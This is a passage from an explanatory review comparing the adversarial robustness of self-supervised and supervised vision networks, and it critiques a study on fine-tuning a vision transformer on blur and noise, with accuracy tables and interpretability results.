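Another possibility is that learning without labels produces more robust features from the start. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, ICCV 2025) compared seven ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels with one trained with labels. None of the eight had adversarial training.

Linear classifiers trained on frozen features from MoCoV3, the best network trained without labels, averaged 80.5% accuracy on clean images from other datasets and 40.3% under attack. With the supervised network, they averaged 74.6% and 31.2%. The figures under attack are averages over many attacks, including universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image, so they can be high even if the strongest attack always succeeds. Since strong attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero,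 scores above 30% suggest that many of these attacks were weak.

The ranking also depends on the attack and on whether the network stays frozen. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four of the eight networks, using the one-step FGSM attack.

| Pretraining | Linear probe, clean | Linear probe, FGSM | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 91.4% | 42.8% | 96.2% | 62.3% |
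| SimCLR | 91.0% | 37.9% | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| MoCoV3 | 94.7% | 33.0% | 96.9% | 72.0% |
| SwAV | 93.9% | 19.4% | 96.8% | 79.9% |

Under FGSM, the supervised network was the most robust of the eight with a linear probe and the least robust after fine-tuning. Çağatan and colleagues traced part of the difference to the probes. They measured the average change in direction of the class scores and divided it by that of the representation. The ratio was 3.1 for SwAV and 1.8 for the supervised network, so SwAV's probe magnified the disturbance more. Across the eight networks, those with higher ratios tended to lose more accuracy. A probe can therefore perform poorly on perturbed inputs because the probe itself is unstable, even if the layer it is trained on is fairly stable.

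A network's accuracy loss on ImageNet strongly predicted its loss with linear probes on other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.93. After fine-tuning, the correlation was still 0.88 for universal perturbations but only 0.12 for perturbations computed separately for each image. Linear probes are therefore a good guide to the pretrained features, but not to how well a fine-tuned network will resist most attacks.

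Pretraining without labels does not obviously weaken the representation, since six of the seven networks transferred better than the supervised one on clean images. But it provides too little robustness to replace adversarial training. In a ranking of pretrained networks with adversarially trained linear probes, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) places three supervised networks with robust pretraining third, fifth and sixth. EVA-02, a large transformer trained without labels, came 12th.

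### Fine-tuning on blur or noise

Training seems to add robustness with almost no drawback when the perturbations are fixed in advance. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet vision transformer on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at three strengths. On new blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 72.5% with the weakest training blur and to 75.3% with the strongest. Training on noise similarly improved accuracy on noisy images. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

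The gains from training on blur didn't carry over to noise, or vice versa. Fine-tuning also didn't seem to affect the internal features. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders near the end of the original and fine-tuned networks, then compared the features that were active for a clean image and its corrupted copy. The similarity between the two was almost the same before and after fine-tuning.

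This is limited evidence that the representation stayed intact. The study compared clean and corrupted images within each network, so the features could have changed between networks without affecting the comparison. It also used the vectors for individual image patches, while the classifier reads a separate summary vector. The network did change internally, because the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer. With 1,000 test images, the study could also have missed a drop of about a percentage point in clean accuracy.

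The network was fine-tuned on corruptions, without a search for the changes that would harm it most, despite the word "adversarial" in the title. Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, so a network trained on it can keep features that only an adversary can reverse, along with the clean accuracy they provide. Fine-tuning on corruptions avoids most of the loss of clean accuracy because it doesn't address the harder problem of resisting adversarial perturbations.
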